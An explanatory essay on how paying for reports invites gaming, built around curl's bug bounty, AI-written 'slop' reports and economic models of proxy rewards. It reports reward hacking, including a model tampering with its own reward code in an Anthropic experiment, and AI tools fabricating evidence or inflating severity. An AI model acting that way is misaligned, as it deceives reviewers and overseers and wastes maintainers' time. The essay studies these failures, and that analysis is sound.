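# Gaming of Proxy Rewards by AI Agents Paid for Producing Reports

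## Paying an AI agent for reports, and why the payment is a proxy

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps. Many agents now finish by writing a report, which here means a written claim that somebody submits for a reward. Examples include vulnerability reports (claims that software has a security flaw), support tickets, audit findings, and research reports. Whoever rewards the report wants some benefit from it, such as a repaired flaw or a better decision. Because that benefit tends to come late, if at all, the reward usually depends on something easier to observe, such as the report's arrival, a grade, or a reviewer's acceptance. Gaming means collecting the reward without providing the benefit.

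Much of the evidence comes from bug bounties, programmes in which a software maker pays outsiders who find and report security flaws. They are a good test case because they pay real money and because at least one project has published the bad reports along with the good ones.

### One report, from draft to payment

Paying an AI agent for reports involves four parties. The agent writes the report. The operator is the person or firm that runs the agent and receives any money it earns. The payer rewards reports, and the reviewer decides whether a report is true.

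Suppose an operator has an agent read the source code of curl, a free data-transfer tool that runs on phones, cars and televisions. The agent picks out a passage that looks unsafe and drafts a report claiming that an attacker could exploit it. The operator submits the draft, perhaps after reading it. Until the end of January 2026, the report would have gone to curl's bounty programme on HackerOne, a platform that connects software makers with people who hunt for flaws. According to *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026), the software maker normally decides what is in scope and how much a flaw is worth, while the platform decides who may file and which submissions get through.

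People then have to read the report. In Help Net Security's *Behind the scenes of cURL with its founder*, Daniel Stenberg explains that only the reporter and a security team of seven maintainers can see a new report, and that the team starts assessing its claims immediately. This first review, called triage, sorts valid claims from invalid ones and urgent claims from minor ones. Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, lists the work that follows if a claim passes triage: verify the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code, write a public advisory, and keep talking to the reporter throughout.

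A reporter is normally paid once the system's owner agrees that the flaw is genuine, according to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports*. At curl, Stenberg writes, a separate project called the Internet Bug Bounty funded the rewards for many years, while curl's own maintainers reviewed the reports. The maintainers therefore spent an afternoon on a bad report for which the funder paid nothing.

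### Money for the operator, reward for the model

"Paying an agent" can mean two quite different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

When a bounty programme pays for a report, the money goes to the agent's operator. The payment does not change the parameters of the agent's language model, which are numbers its developer set during training. The incentive therefore applies to the operator, who chooses the model, writes its instructions, and decides how many drafts to file and whether anyone checks them first. The operator can tell the agent that accepted reports earn money. The agent may well act on that as it would on any other instruction, in a way that depends on its training.

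Reward reaches the agent itself during training. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's outputs and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Here the developer is the payer and the score is the payment. The model need not want the score in any human sense, because the adjustments alone make it tend to repeat whatever scored well in training.

An older experiment, described in Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), trained a model on a series of tasks that each gave it some opportunity to cheat. Early tasks rewarded agreement with a user's political views, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. The researchers then gave the model access to a version of its own training code. It tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, though nobody had trained it to do that, while a model trained only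 to be helpful never tried in 100,000 trials. The result shows that a score can change a model's behavior in situations where nobody applied the score. It doesn't estimate what commercial models do, because the rate is tiny and the researchers built the situation to invite cheating.

Fines, deposits and bans act on an agent's operator, so they change what the agent files only if the operator responds to them. A flaw in a training score affects the model wherever it is used, including in reports that nobody pays for. Payments can also become part of training. If an operator trains a model on a record of which past reports earned bounties, the reviewers' payment decisions become a training score, including their mistakes.

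### Why either payment is a proxy

A proxy reward is a reward tied to a measurable stand-in for what the payer wants. Both the bounty and the training score are proxies. The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem with proxies while writing about British monetary policy. Goodhart's law, as quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), is that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied the evaluation of social programmes, warned in the 1970s that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the number and the more it will distort the process it tracks. In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, the management scholar Steven Kerr (1995) updated his 1975 argument that it is a mistake to reward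 one thing while hoping for another.

People now use "Goodhart's law" more loosely than Goodhart did, to mean that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once someone makes it a target. Vulnerability reports are an example. A long, detailed, fluent report used to be decent evidence that a competent person had spent time on the code, because producing one without doing the work was tedious. Stenberg told Computer Weekly that bad reports were once easy to spot, but that he now receives large, detailed submissions that look plausible and often turn out to be wrong. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of why bounty reports fail, likewise describes AI-generated submissions that look convincing at first glance but contain fabricated evidence. Reviewers still have to spend time reading the detail, but they can no longer infer much from it about the work behind a report.

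One of Kerr's examples resembles paying an AI agent for reports, because it concerns experts paid for written judgements. In Broward County, Florida, court-appointed psychiatrists examined elderly or disabled people to establish whether they could manage their own affairs. The psychiatrists earned $325 for a finding of incapacity and $125 for a finding of competence. Of 598 proceedings that began and ended in 1993, 570 ended in a verdict of incapacity. We can't tell from that count how many verdicts were wrong, since people presumably bring such cases when they already suspect incapacity. But the fees were clearly flawed whatever the error rate, because the court wanted a correct examination and paid $200 more for one of the two answers.

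A bug bounty works the same way. It pays people who report a flaw but not those who report a careful search that found none, although a software maker might greatly value that second kind of report from someone it trusted.

Some proxies track a report's usefulness more closely than others. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), an analysis of AI-driven flaw-finding, separates the raw count of candidate reports, which measures how much text a system produces, from the count of accepted findings, which measures confirmed security value. Paying for accepted findings is better than paying for every report submitted. But acceptance is still a proxy, because it depends on a reviewer's judgement on a given day, and a payer can accept a true report about a flaw that no attacker would bother to exploit.

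Researchers use the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" for cases where a system scores well on a reward without doing what the reward's designer wanted. Anthropic recounts the standard example of an AI trained on a boat-racing game, which learned that it could score more by circling the checkpoints forever than by finishing the course. An operator who files a hundred reports without reading them, hoping a few will pay, is doing much the same thing, with money as the reward.

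### When filing pays

Whether an operator gains by filing a report depends on three quantities. Let p be the chance that the payer accepts the report, B the payment on acceptance, and c the cost of producing and submitting it. On average, filing brings in pB and costs c, so it pays whenever

pB > c.

Suppose p is 0.05 and B is $500, so the expected income from one report is $25. If a person has to study the code and write the report by hand, c might be $200. Each filing then loses $175 on average, so people would soon stop filing. If an agent can write the same report for $1, each filing gains $24 on average, even though the report still has only a one-in-twenty chance of being right.

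Rearranging the condition shows that a report is worth filing if p is above c/B. This threshold is 40% at a cost of $200 and 0.2% at a cost of $1.

Writing a report used to take enough effort to deter people who did not believe in their own reports, although nobody had designed it as a filter. Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group, told Computer Weekly that bounties in effect compensated hunters for effort and skill, and that AI tools undermine that assumption. Katie Moussouris, who pioneered bounties at Microsoft and for the US government, described the limiting case in the same article: "Any payment can be enough incentive for low-cost AI labour." Her claim follows from the inequality, because as c approaches zero, any positive B satisfies it for any report with some chance of acceptance.

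This kind of payment can also make it unprofitable for an operator to check whether its reports are true, even if it has no intention of lying. Suppose the operator has 100 drafts, of which five are true, and could find out which five by spending $50 on each draft. Submitting all 100 brings in $2,500 for $100 of writing. Checking them first brings in the same $2,500 but costs another $5,000. If invalid reports carry no penalty and submitting a finished draft is free, even a $1 check would waste money, because the payer's reviewers will sort the reports at no charge to the operator.

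The filing condition treats p as fixed, but bounty programmes generally pay only the first valid report of a flaw, so p falls as more people run similar tools on the same code. In the model that Oyama and colleagues use, researchers join until the expected payoff of one more searcher just covers the cost of taking part. This applies the filing condition to joining a programme instead of to a single report. Their payoff also includes a reputational gain on top of the bounty. Ending payment to stop gaming would therefore not reduce B to zero, because a credited security finding still has value on a CV.

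### What the same reports cost the payer

The reviewer's time appears nowhere in pB > c. The operator has no reason to count it.

If each report takes one hour to review and a share q of reports turns out to be valid (the confirmed rate), then finding one valid report takes 1/q hours of review. That is about 6.7 hours at a confirmed rate of 15% and 20 hours at 5%. The one-hour figure is illustrative, but the two rates roughly match curl's. Stenberg reports that somewhat more than 15% of its submissions used to be confirmed vulnerabilities, and that the share fell below 5% from 2025.

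One hour is also too low. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimates that each report occupies three or four people, each for perhaps 30 minutes and sometimes as long as three hours. That is 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report, or 30 to 240 per valid report at a 5% confirmed rate. The true average must be well below the top of that range, which assumes that every report takes four people three hours each. But some members of the team have only about three hours a week for curl, and one difficult report can take all of that time.

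With the illustrative figures, the operator spends $20 to produce twenty reports at $1 each and earns $500. The payer spends that $500 plus 20 hours of skilled labour, which probably costs more than the bounty. Nineteen of those hours are spent on claims that are false, out of scope or unsupported.

The problem predates language models. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) described programmes riddled with invalid reports and partly blamed misaligned incentives between hunters and organisations. Language models have made the problem much worse by making reports easier to write. Review is still largely manual, according to *From Reviewers' Lens*, and has not become easier to the same degree.

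### Gaming, honest error and overload

A payer with a full inbox and tired reviewers may conclude that people are gaming the scheme, and sometimes they are. In the notice closing its bounty, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, curl blamed incentives to "make up" problems in bad faith. The remedy for that kind of gaming is to change the filing condition so that worthless reports are more burdensome to file or less likely to earn payment.

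But a false report can also come from someone who believes it. Stenberg, who has little patience with bad reports, concedes that many of the people who send them seem to think they are helping. AI tools also make such errors when no bounty is offered. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the curl team's review of 45 findings from an AI scanner, of which the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one was backwards, so the recommended fix would have introduced the flaw it warned about. The scanner had therefore found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases, and most of its errors were ordinary bugs labelled as vulnerabilities. Money for an operator can't easily explain those errors, since curl had stopped paying. A training score that favoured dramatic findings could, but the count doesn't test that explanation.

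Clearly stating what counts as a vulnerability, with examples of what doesn't, would do more good than fining people for this sort of mistake. So would getting feedback to whoever maintains the tool.

A high volume of reports can also strain a team when most of them are fine. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) records that curl's confirmed rate had recovered to 15 or 16% by April 2026, with no bounty on offer. But the team was in worse trouble than before, because submissions had risen from about two a week in the first half of 2025 to more than one a day by May 2026. At an illustrative hour per report, review time per valid report had fallen from 20 hours to under 7, but total review time had risen from two hours a week to more than seven. Each valid report also needs a patch and an advisory.

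The confirmed rate alone would have missed this, so a payer should also watch the total hours. Tougher penalties don't help against overload, because the reports are good and rejecting them leaves real flaws open. The remedy is more reviewers, or reports that arrive with more of the work already done. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* predicts that reward programmes will move towards paying a premium for reports that include a reliable reproduction of the flaw, guidance for a patch and tests to keep the flaw from returning.

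## What happened when AI-written reports met bug bounties

curl paid for vulnerability reports from April 2019 until 31 January 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, describes the closure as an attempt to reduce "the terror reporting". For most of those years he had no reason to close anything. The programme paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each, and Stenberg still says that it made curl better.

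### How the bounty filled with bad reports

Most reports to curl were wrong long before chatbots could write them. In 2022 Stenberg counted 129 reports over the previous two years, of which 17 (13%) described real vulnerabilities. By early 2024 the bounty had drawn 415 reports, of which 64 were vulnerabilities, 77 were mostly ordinary bugs, and 274 were neither. He blamed some of the invalid reports on "luck seekers", who searched the source code for suspicious patterns and sent in the matches without studying them. He could dismiss their reports about as fast as spam.

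A report from December 2023 took longer to assess. A user with a decent record on HackerOne claimed to have found a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The report was tidy and included a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times over nineteen minutes, found no overflow, and asked where it was. The user's replies contained more invented details, and he closed the report that afternoon. He suspected a language model had written the replies, but he couldn't be sure.

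Most of the fall in curl's confirmed rate in 2025, from above 15% to below 5%, must have come from an increase in bad reports. The programme had confirmed 64 vulnerabilities by early 2024 and 87 by the time it ended, so it confirmed about 11 a year in its last two years, compared with about 14 a year before. Stenberg wonders whether the early years used up the easy finds, but this decline would by itself have lowered a 15% rate only to about 12%.

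The number of reports written by AI is harder to determine. In July 2025 Stenberg estimated that about 20% of the year's submissions were "AI slop", his term for worthless machine-written reports, and that about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. He suspected that AI was also involved in many of the remaining three-quarters, which were neither confirmed vulnerabilities nor obviously machine-made.

Stenberg also described the programme's last days in his weekly email, *Daniel's week*. Seven reports arrived within sixteen hours in the second week of January 2026. According to his email of 16 January, some described real bugs but none described a vulnerability. The programme had already received twenty reports that year.

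### After the money stopped

On 1 February curl stopped paying rewards and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, which hosts its code. According to the notice that TechRadar quotes, the project would also no longer help researchers claim rewards for curl flaws from anyone else.

Only eight reports arrived through GitHub in just under a month, according to Stenberg's email of 27 February. The team confirmed one of them, a mistake that had been in the code for more than two decades. Some slop still arrived, even though nobody was offering to pay for it.

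In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) called the move to GitHub a mistake. His complaints were mostly about GitHub itself rather than the quality of the reports. GitHub gave curl no way to publish rejected reports or tag them as slop, and curl wants everyone to be able to see how it handled each report. On 1 March, curl made HackerOne its official channel again, still without paying for reports. New reports came in as soon as it reopened, and Stenberg felt as if people had been waiting for it.

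Then the reports got better. By mid-April one was arriving every 20 hours on average, according to Stenberg's email of 18 April, and the confirmed rate was back at 15 or 16%. He believes that almost every report now involves AI, judging by the wording and by the long, detailed duplicates that different people send in. The maintainer of HAProxy, a program that spreads web traffic across servers, has the same trouble with duplicates. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* quotes his view that keeping a flaw secret until a patch is ready is now pointless when a widely available tool can find the same flaw the next day.

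curl's release of 24 June fixed 18 vulnerabilities that had received CVEs, the public identifiers for known flaws, which was a record for the project. The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports for the whole of July so that they could rest. Stenberg thought this was possibly their best decision in a long while. By autumn they had 22 more vulnerabilities waiting for the release of 14 October. One of them was the first since October 2023 that curl had graded HIGH, the second most serious of its four levels.

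In May, Stenberg projected that curl would publish at least 60 CVEs in 2026. The bug bounty took almost seven years to produce 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

### What removing the money did

After curl stopped paying for reports, the junk disappeared and good reports took its place. This does not establish that ending payment caused the improvement, because it was a natural experiment: no researcher controlled the conditions, and several changed at nearly the same time. The weekly rates below are calculated from Stenberg's counts.

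| Period | Bounty | Channel | Reports per week | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | about 2 | about 5% |
| 1–16 January 2026 | Yes | HackerOne | about 9 | none of the seven in one burst |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | about 2 | 1 of 8 |
| Mid-April 2026 | No | HackerOne | about 8 | 15–16% |

The number of reports fell by more than three-quarters between January and February, when curl stopped paying for them and left HackerOne on the same day. Stenberg wrote in an email on 12 February that it was too early to tell the two effects apart. March offers a better comparison, because curl returned to HackerOne but still paid no reward. Reports resumed at once, and by April they were arriving at about January's rate, so a good part of February's drop probably came from the change of channel. Some of those who filed in March may have been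 holding reports back, but that wouldn't explain April's rate.

February's eight reports are also too few to show whether quality improved. The chance of finding exactly one vulnerability among them would have been 28% if the true confirmed rate were still 5%, and 38% if it had risen to 15%. Those chances are too close for the result to be much evidence for one rate over the other.

HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, over the four quarters before curl stopped paying them. The number of reports to curl rose sharply, while the numbers for Ruby, Node and Rails stayed flat or declined slightly. A bounty alone therefore wasn't enough to cause the surge. Stenberg still suspects that money was a big part of the explanation, and he may be right if it acted in combination with something peculiar to curl.

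He doesn't claim to know what that was. It may be curl's fame. It may also be that curl is written in C, where programmers manage memory by hand and memory errors are easy to allege. Of the 21 reports on Stenberg's July 2025 list of slop, 11 have titles that claim a memory error. But much of Ruby and Node is also written in C or its close relative C++, so the language can't be the whole explanation.

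The recovery in spring 2026, by contrast, happened across many projects at once. When Stenberg asked on social media whether other projects were seeing more and better reports, people from more than two dozen said yes, including Ruby, Django, Firefox and the Linux kernel. He calls the poll unscientific, and people who had noticed a change were presumably more likely to answer. Even so, a change that reached so many projects can't have come mainly from curl's decision to stop paying. When a reader asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting under his handle bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". He also told Elektroniktidningen that the main cause was better tools, and that HackerOne had done "basically nothing new" that could explain the improvement.

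Ending the bounty may still have driven away people who submitted weak reports in the hope of being paid. In an email of 13 March, Stenberg wrote that no reporter had questioned the lack of a reward since the bounty ended, which suggests that the remaining reporters knew curl no longer paid. But slop could have disappeared either because fortune hunters left or because the same people started using better tools. Separating these explanations would require the spring figures for similar projects that kept paying. If slop disappeared there too, ending the bounty explains little of its disappearance at curl.

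The evidence is clearer that good reports did not depend on the bounty. When Stenberg ended it, he predicted that the most valued reporters would still report flaws. Since then, curl has confirmed vulnerabilities far faster than it ever did while paying. Luna Tong of Anthropic reported the HIGH flaw on 15 September, using the company's OSS Scanner. Stenberg says the team confirmed it within hours.

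Reporters can still benefit from finding bugs when no bounty is paid. After the June release, the security firm AISLE published a ranking of organisations by the number of curl CVEs each had found, with itself at the top. Security Affairs' *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* quotes the firm's claim that its system can outperform frontier models at a fraction of the cost. A CVE in software as widely used as curl is good advertising. A less famous project that stopped paying might lose its good reporters along with the bad ones.

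A CVE can also be a goal in itself. In February, after the bounty had ended, a reporter whose claim curl had rejected appealed to Mitre, which helps run the CVE system, to issue one anyway.

### Real bugs with the wrong label

The 2023 WebSocket report described an overflow that didn't exist. The OSS Scanner's 45 findings far more often exaggerated the importance of a real fault than described one that didn't exist. The table compares these findings with the bounty's reports up to early 2024.

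| Verdict | Bounty reports to early 2024 | OSS Scanner findings, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 64 (15%) | 5 (11%) |
| Ordinary bug | 77 (19%) | 36 (80%) |
| Neither | 274 (66%) | 4 (9%) |

The two confirmed rates are close, but the batches are very different. Two-thirds of the reports in the older batch described nothing worth fixing, while nine in ten findings in the newer batch led to something real. A payer looking only at the confirmed rate would have concluded that the scanner was slightly worse than the public.

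The comparison is uneven because one column covers almost five years of submissions from strangers and the other covers a single scan that curl had asked for. In April 2026 Stenberg wrote that the share of ordinary submissions describing a bug but not a vulnerability was also significantly higher than before. His email of 11 April describes another kind of near miss, in which the reporter had found only unclear documentation.

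The bounty rewarded reporters for exaggerating severity. LWN, reporting on Stenberg's talk at the FOSDEM conference in early 2026, says it paid $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. "That's sort of the pipe dream; that's why every report is labeled critical," Stenberg said. Adding the label took no effort, and if the team corrected it, the reporter still got the smaller sum. The average payment was about $1,150, so few people can have received close to the top rate.

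Exaggerated flaws are harder to police than invented ones because severity is partly a matter of opinion. Stenberg (2026), in *a CVE dispute*, explains that the curl team grades each flaw only from its own point of view because it can't know how other people use the software. Someone affected by the flaw might reasonably grade it differently.

One such argument concerned a 2022 report about curl's handling of MQTT, a protocol for sending short messages between devices. If a server closed the connection halfway through a message, curl did not detect this and kept trying to read from it. By default nothing stopped the loop, so it could occupy the processor indefinitely. The reporter called this a denial-of-service vulnerability, one that lets an attacker put a system out of action. Stenberg agreed that the bug was real and that a malicious server could trigger it easily. But he reasoned that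 any server can make a transfer last forever by not sending the data, so only programs that already allowed endless transfers were in serious trouble. He fixed the problem but classed it as a bug, not a vulnerability, and the reporter disagreed.

One Friday in April 2026, Stenberg confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the coming release, then changed his mind and reclassified it as an ordinary bug. An agent that gets this kind of case wrong isn't necessarily cheating.

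The HIGH flaw of autumn 2026 shows how a report can exaggerate without saying anything false, by leaving out the conditions an attack requires. The flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on the victim's machine, but only if the victim uploads about 135 kilobytes to that server, the attacker knows what kind of processor the victim has, and the program allocates memory in a particular order that varies between systems. An attempt would most likely cause a crash. Stenberg therefore chose HIGH over CRITICAL.

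Requiring a working demonstration would probably have stopped the WebSocket report, because the overflow did not exist and so could not be triggered. It would not have stopped the MQTT report, whose author could have shown the loop running.

### Other programmes in 2026

On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting product-vulnerability submissions to its open-source reward programme. Bugcrowd, a competitor of HackerOne, has reported that its queue volume rose 334%.

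Neither fact is strong evidence of gaming on its own. A queue can quadruple because people submit made-up reports, because good tools find many real flaws, or because many people report the same flaw. curl's report volume rose sharply in 2025, when most reports were bad, and again in 2026, when they were much better. The Bugcrowd figure would be more informative alongside the platform's confirmed rate and its share of duplicates. Intel has suspended a programme too, but it gave no AI-related reason, so its decision isn't evidence about AI-written reports.

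### Careless people or misleading agents

Stenberg mostly blames people. LWN's account of his talk has a section headed "The problem is humans", and he made a similar point in early 2024, predicting that even a tiny amount of intelligent human checking would greatly improve what AI tools produced.

Stenberg had earlier complained, in a remark quoted by OSNews, that curl had yet to see "a single valid security report done with AI help". That changed in autumn 2025, when two researchers sent curl long lists of possible faults that they had generated with AI analysis tools from ZeroPath and Aisle. In *A new breed of analyzers*, Stenberg (2025) praised the quality of the lists and said that even the items the team dismissed often contained some insight. In his email of 13 December, he wrote that AI-powered tools had found all three of the vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. In his next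 email, a week later, he counted twelve new submissions on HackerOne, none of them confirmed.

curl was still paying throughout those months. The same project, under the same bounty, was receiving excellent AI-assisted work from some people and rubbish from others. This is the best evidence for Stenberg's view, and it counts against any simple claim that AI-written reports are bad.

However, the lists were less accurate than the praise suggests. They eventually came to 809 items, and Stenberg wrote in an email of 17 October that about 15% led to confirmed problems that the team fixed. That figure includes problems of any kind, not only vulnerabilities. The public had done better by that measure, since 34% of the bounty's reports up to early 2024 had identified at least a bug. The maintainers may have been pleased partly because the researchers presented the items as a list of possible issues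 and stayed to work through them. Nobody had to treat 809 separate submissions as emergencies. If so, an operator can help a lot just by stating honestly how sure it is.

Stenberg's own account of 2026 makes it hard to blame the people filing reports. He says the slop vanished because the tools improved, and those people can't all have become conscientious between January and April. If he is right, worse tools must have caused much of the problem.

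The two explanations fit together once one separates the agent's drafts from the operator's checking. Let t be the share of an agent's drafts that are true, and let d be the share of false drafts that the operator catches and discards. If the operator files everything else, the confirmed rate is

q = t / (t + (1 − t)(1 − d)).

An operator who checks nothing has d = 0, so q equals t and the payer receives whatever the tool produces. If t is 5%, the confirmed rate is also 5%, as it was at curl in 2025. If that rate then rises to 15%, the payer can't tell from it whether the tool improved until t was 15% while operators still checked nothing, or the tool stayed the same and operators began to catch 70% of the false drafts.

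The reports from autumn 2025 don't show whether care or tools made the difference, because the skilled researchers differed from the HackerOne submitters in both. ZeroPath and Aisle are built for finding flaws, but nobody knows what the HackerOne submitters used, and some may have pasted code into an ordinary chatbot. A proper test would give many operators the same tool and compare their reports.

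Even that would measure carelessness, not gaming. An operator games the payment when it files claims it doubts, or avoids checking them, because filing pays anyway. In July 2025, Stenberg thought many of curl's bad reporters didn't fit that description, because they meant well and had been misled by AI marketing. By January 2026, he increasingly sensed bad faith in people who argued at great length that a finding was critical but never offered to write a fix. These are impressions rather than measurements, though both may be accurate about different people.

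The agent's own records would be better evidence. If an agent's log shows that it failed to trigger a flaw and told its operator so, but the filed report claims a working attack, the operator is responsible for the false claim. If the agent told its operator that the attack had worked when its log shows that no test ever ran, the false claim began with the agent, and an honest operator could have passed it on. A payer sees only the finished report, which looks the same in both cases.

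Researchers could also run an experiment without an operator. They could run one model many times on the same code, tell it in half of the runs that accepted reports earn money, and have reviewers grade the findings without knowing which runs mentioned money. If the model inflated severity only in those runs, the operator's instructions would need to change. If it did so equally in both halves, the cause would lie in the model or in the rest of its instructions. The OSS Scanner's 36 mislabelled bugs, found with no bounty on offer, hint at the second explanation. But Anthropic both trained the scanner's models and chose its instructions, and a company promoting a new tool has its own reasons to want vulnerabilities.

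## Predicting how a payment for reports will be gamed

A payer can predict much of the gaming before the first report arrives by listing everything they want from a report, and then everything that changes how much the filer receives. The payer then asks, for each item on the first list, what a filer would gain by neglecting it and spending the effort on something from the second.

For curl's bounty, the first list might have been: the flaw is real, the claimed severity is right, nobody has reported it before, the team can confirm it quickly, the reporter helps with the fix, and the report admits any doubts. The second list was shorter, because payment depended mainly on whether the team agreed that the flaw was a vulnerability and how severe they judged it to be. The differences between the lists suggest that reporters would inflate severity, not help with the fix, and not admit doubts.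 Stenberg complained about the first two.

The second list should record what reviewers respond to in practice, which may differ from the stated payment criteria. For example, a tired reviewer may give a long, fluent report more credit than it deserves, even though no bounty offers money for length or good English.

### When the payment covers number but not accuracy

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the economics behind the two lists. In its model, a worker divides effort between several tasks and receives a fixed sum plus a commission on whatever the employer can measure. The simplest version assumes that the worker minds only the total effort, not how it is divided, so spending more time on one task leaves less for the others. It also assumes that people will do some work without any commission.

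Such a worker compares what the next hour would earn on each task. If one task earns a commission and the employer can't measure the other, the worker earns nothing from the unmeasured task and spends no time on it.

Suppose an operator will spend ten hours a week on reports for a fixed fee. Each hour of drafting with its agent produces ten reports. With no prior investigation of the code, 5% of them are true, and each hour of investigation raises that share by ten percentage points. If the operator investigates for h hours and drafts for g hours, the number of true reports is

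10g × (0.05 + 0.1h) = g(0.5 + h).

An even split of the ten hours is very close to the best one. The operator earns the same however it divides the time, so it loses nothing by dividing it as the payer asks.

If the payer now offers $1 per report, true or false, an hour of drafting earns $10 and an hour of investigation earns nothing, so the operator stops investigating. The payment also makes longer hours worthwhile. If the effort of working T hours costs the operator the equivalent of (T − 10)² dollars, the operator works until the marginal cost reaches $10 per hour, at T = 15.

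| Payment | Hours investigating | Hours drafting | Reports filed | True reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | 5 | 5 | 50 | 27.5 |
| $1 per report | 0 | 15 | 150 | 7.5 |

The operator works harder, and the payer gets three times as many reports but only about a quarter as many true ones.

Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a stronger result for work that is worthless unless the worker puts effort into the unmeasured task. In that case the best contract of this kind pays a fixed sum and no commission, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. The theorem doesn't quite cover the example, because 5% of the uninvestigated reports are true and so have some value. If that share were above about 27%, paying per report would produce more true reports than the fixed fee. At 30%, paying per report would produce 45 true reports from 150 filings, and the fixed fee would produce 42 from 65. The payer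 would have to review 85 more reports to gain three true ones, so the fixed fee might still be better.

An open programme can't pay everyone a fixed fee, because anyone could turn up and collect it. A fixed fee suits an employee or a contracted firm, whom the payer can instruct and later decline to rehire. A programme open to strangers has to measure accuracy, usually by paying only for accepted reports. This again rewards investigation. But the payment still doesn't account for reviewers' time, so weak drafts that take little effort can remain worth filing.

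Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, and offer strong incentives only to the first. In a bounty, this could mean paying finders for flaws that the payer can reproduce and paying a separate reviewer a flat fee to judge severity. Finders would then earn nothing extra for calling a flaw critical.

### Four ways a measure can fail

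Measuring quality brings its own problems. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which the link between a measure and a goal can break.

The mildest form, regressional Goodhart, can occur without dishonesty. A reviewer's score reflects the report's quality plus some error, so choosing the highest-scoring reports also selects for errors that raised their scores. If reviewers mistake polish for competence, merely polished reports will be overrepresented among the top scorers. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, and the variance of quality is four times that of error, a report that scores five points above average is, on average, only four points better than average.

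A payer could accept that, since a higher score would still mean a better report on average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) confirms that normally distributed errors do little harm. But if very large errors are more common than very large differences in quality, the score and the goal can become negatively correlated among the highest scores. This may happen with claimed severity, because few real flaws are catastrophic but a report's author can invent a flaw of any severity.

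Length is a good example of the extremal variant, in which people push a measure outside the range where it used to work. Three-page reports written by people don't show what length means in an agent's thirty-page report. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation. A sharp change outside the familiar range is harder to anticipate than ordinary error within it. Ignoring length beyond the familiar range when setting the payment would remove the reward for exceeding it.

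In the causal variant, the payer's own action breaks the link between the proxy and the quality of the report. Suppose reports with steps for reproducing the flaw have usually been true, because careful people bothered to write the steps. If the payer makes the steps compulsory, every report will include them, even if the reporter never tried them, and their presence will no longer separate careful reporters from careless ones. The payer would have to run the steps to learn anything from them.

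The adversarial variant involves someone whose aims differ from the payer's. An obvious example is labelling every flaw critical. A worse one would be a contributor who slips a flaw into an open-source project and later collects a bounty for reporting it. This resembles the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

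*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful and that "regressional" hardly describes what Goodhart's law was originally about. The first complaint is fair, since most deliberate gaming of a bounty would count as adversarial, and a dishonest filer can exploit any of the other weaknesses. But it is still useful for a payer to distinguish error from deliberate gaming, because more accurate scoring is enough to reduce the regressional problem, while a filer who is trying to beat the score will adapt to the change.

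### Whether any proxy is safe

It would be convenient to find a simple measure that nobody could game. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, showed how rarely one exists. They compare policies, meaning complete rules for how an agent behaves. Let J₁ be the expected true reward of a policy and J₂ its expected proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

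J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, switching from π′ to π increases the payment and makes the payer worse off.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic and bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because no set of cleaned rooms scores higher on it than another set while being worth less to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although it is worth half as much. Leaving rooms out of the reward is safe here only if their combined value is no greater than that of any single rewarded room.

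A bounty that pays per accepted report doesn't account for reviewers' time. Suppose a true report is worth ten hours of reviewers' time to the payer, and every report takes one hour to review. An operator who files 100 unread drafts, five of them true, provides 50 hours' worth of benefit but uses 100 hours of review. An operator who files five careful reports, four of them true, provides 40 hours' worth of benefit and uses five hours of review. The bounty pays the first operator more, even though that operator left the payer worse off than if nobody had filed anything.

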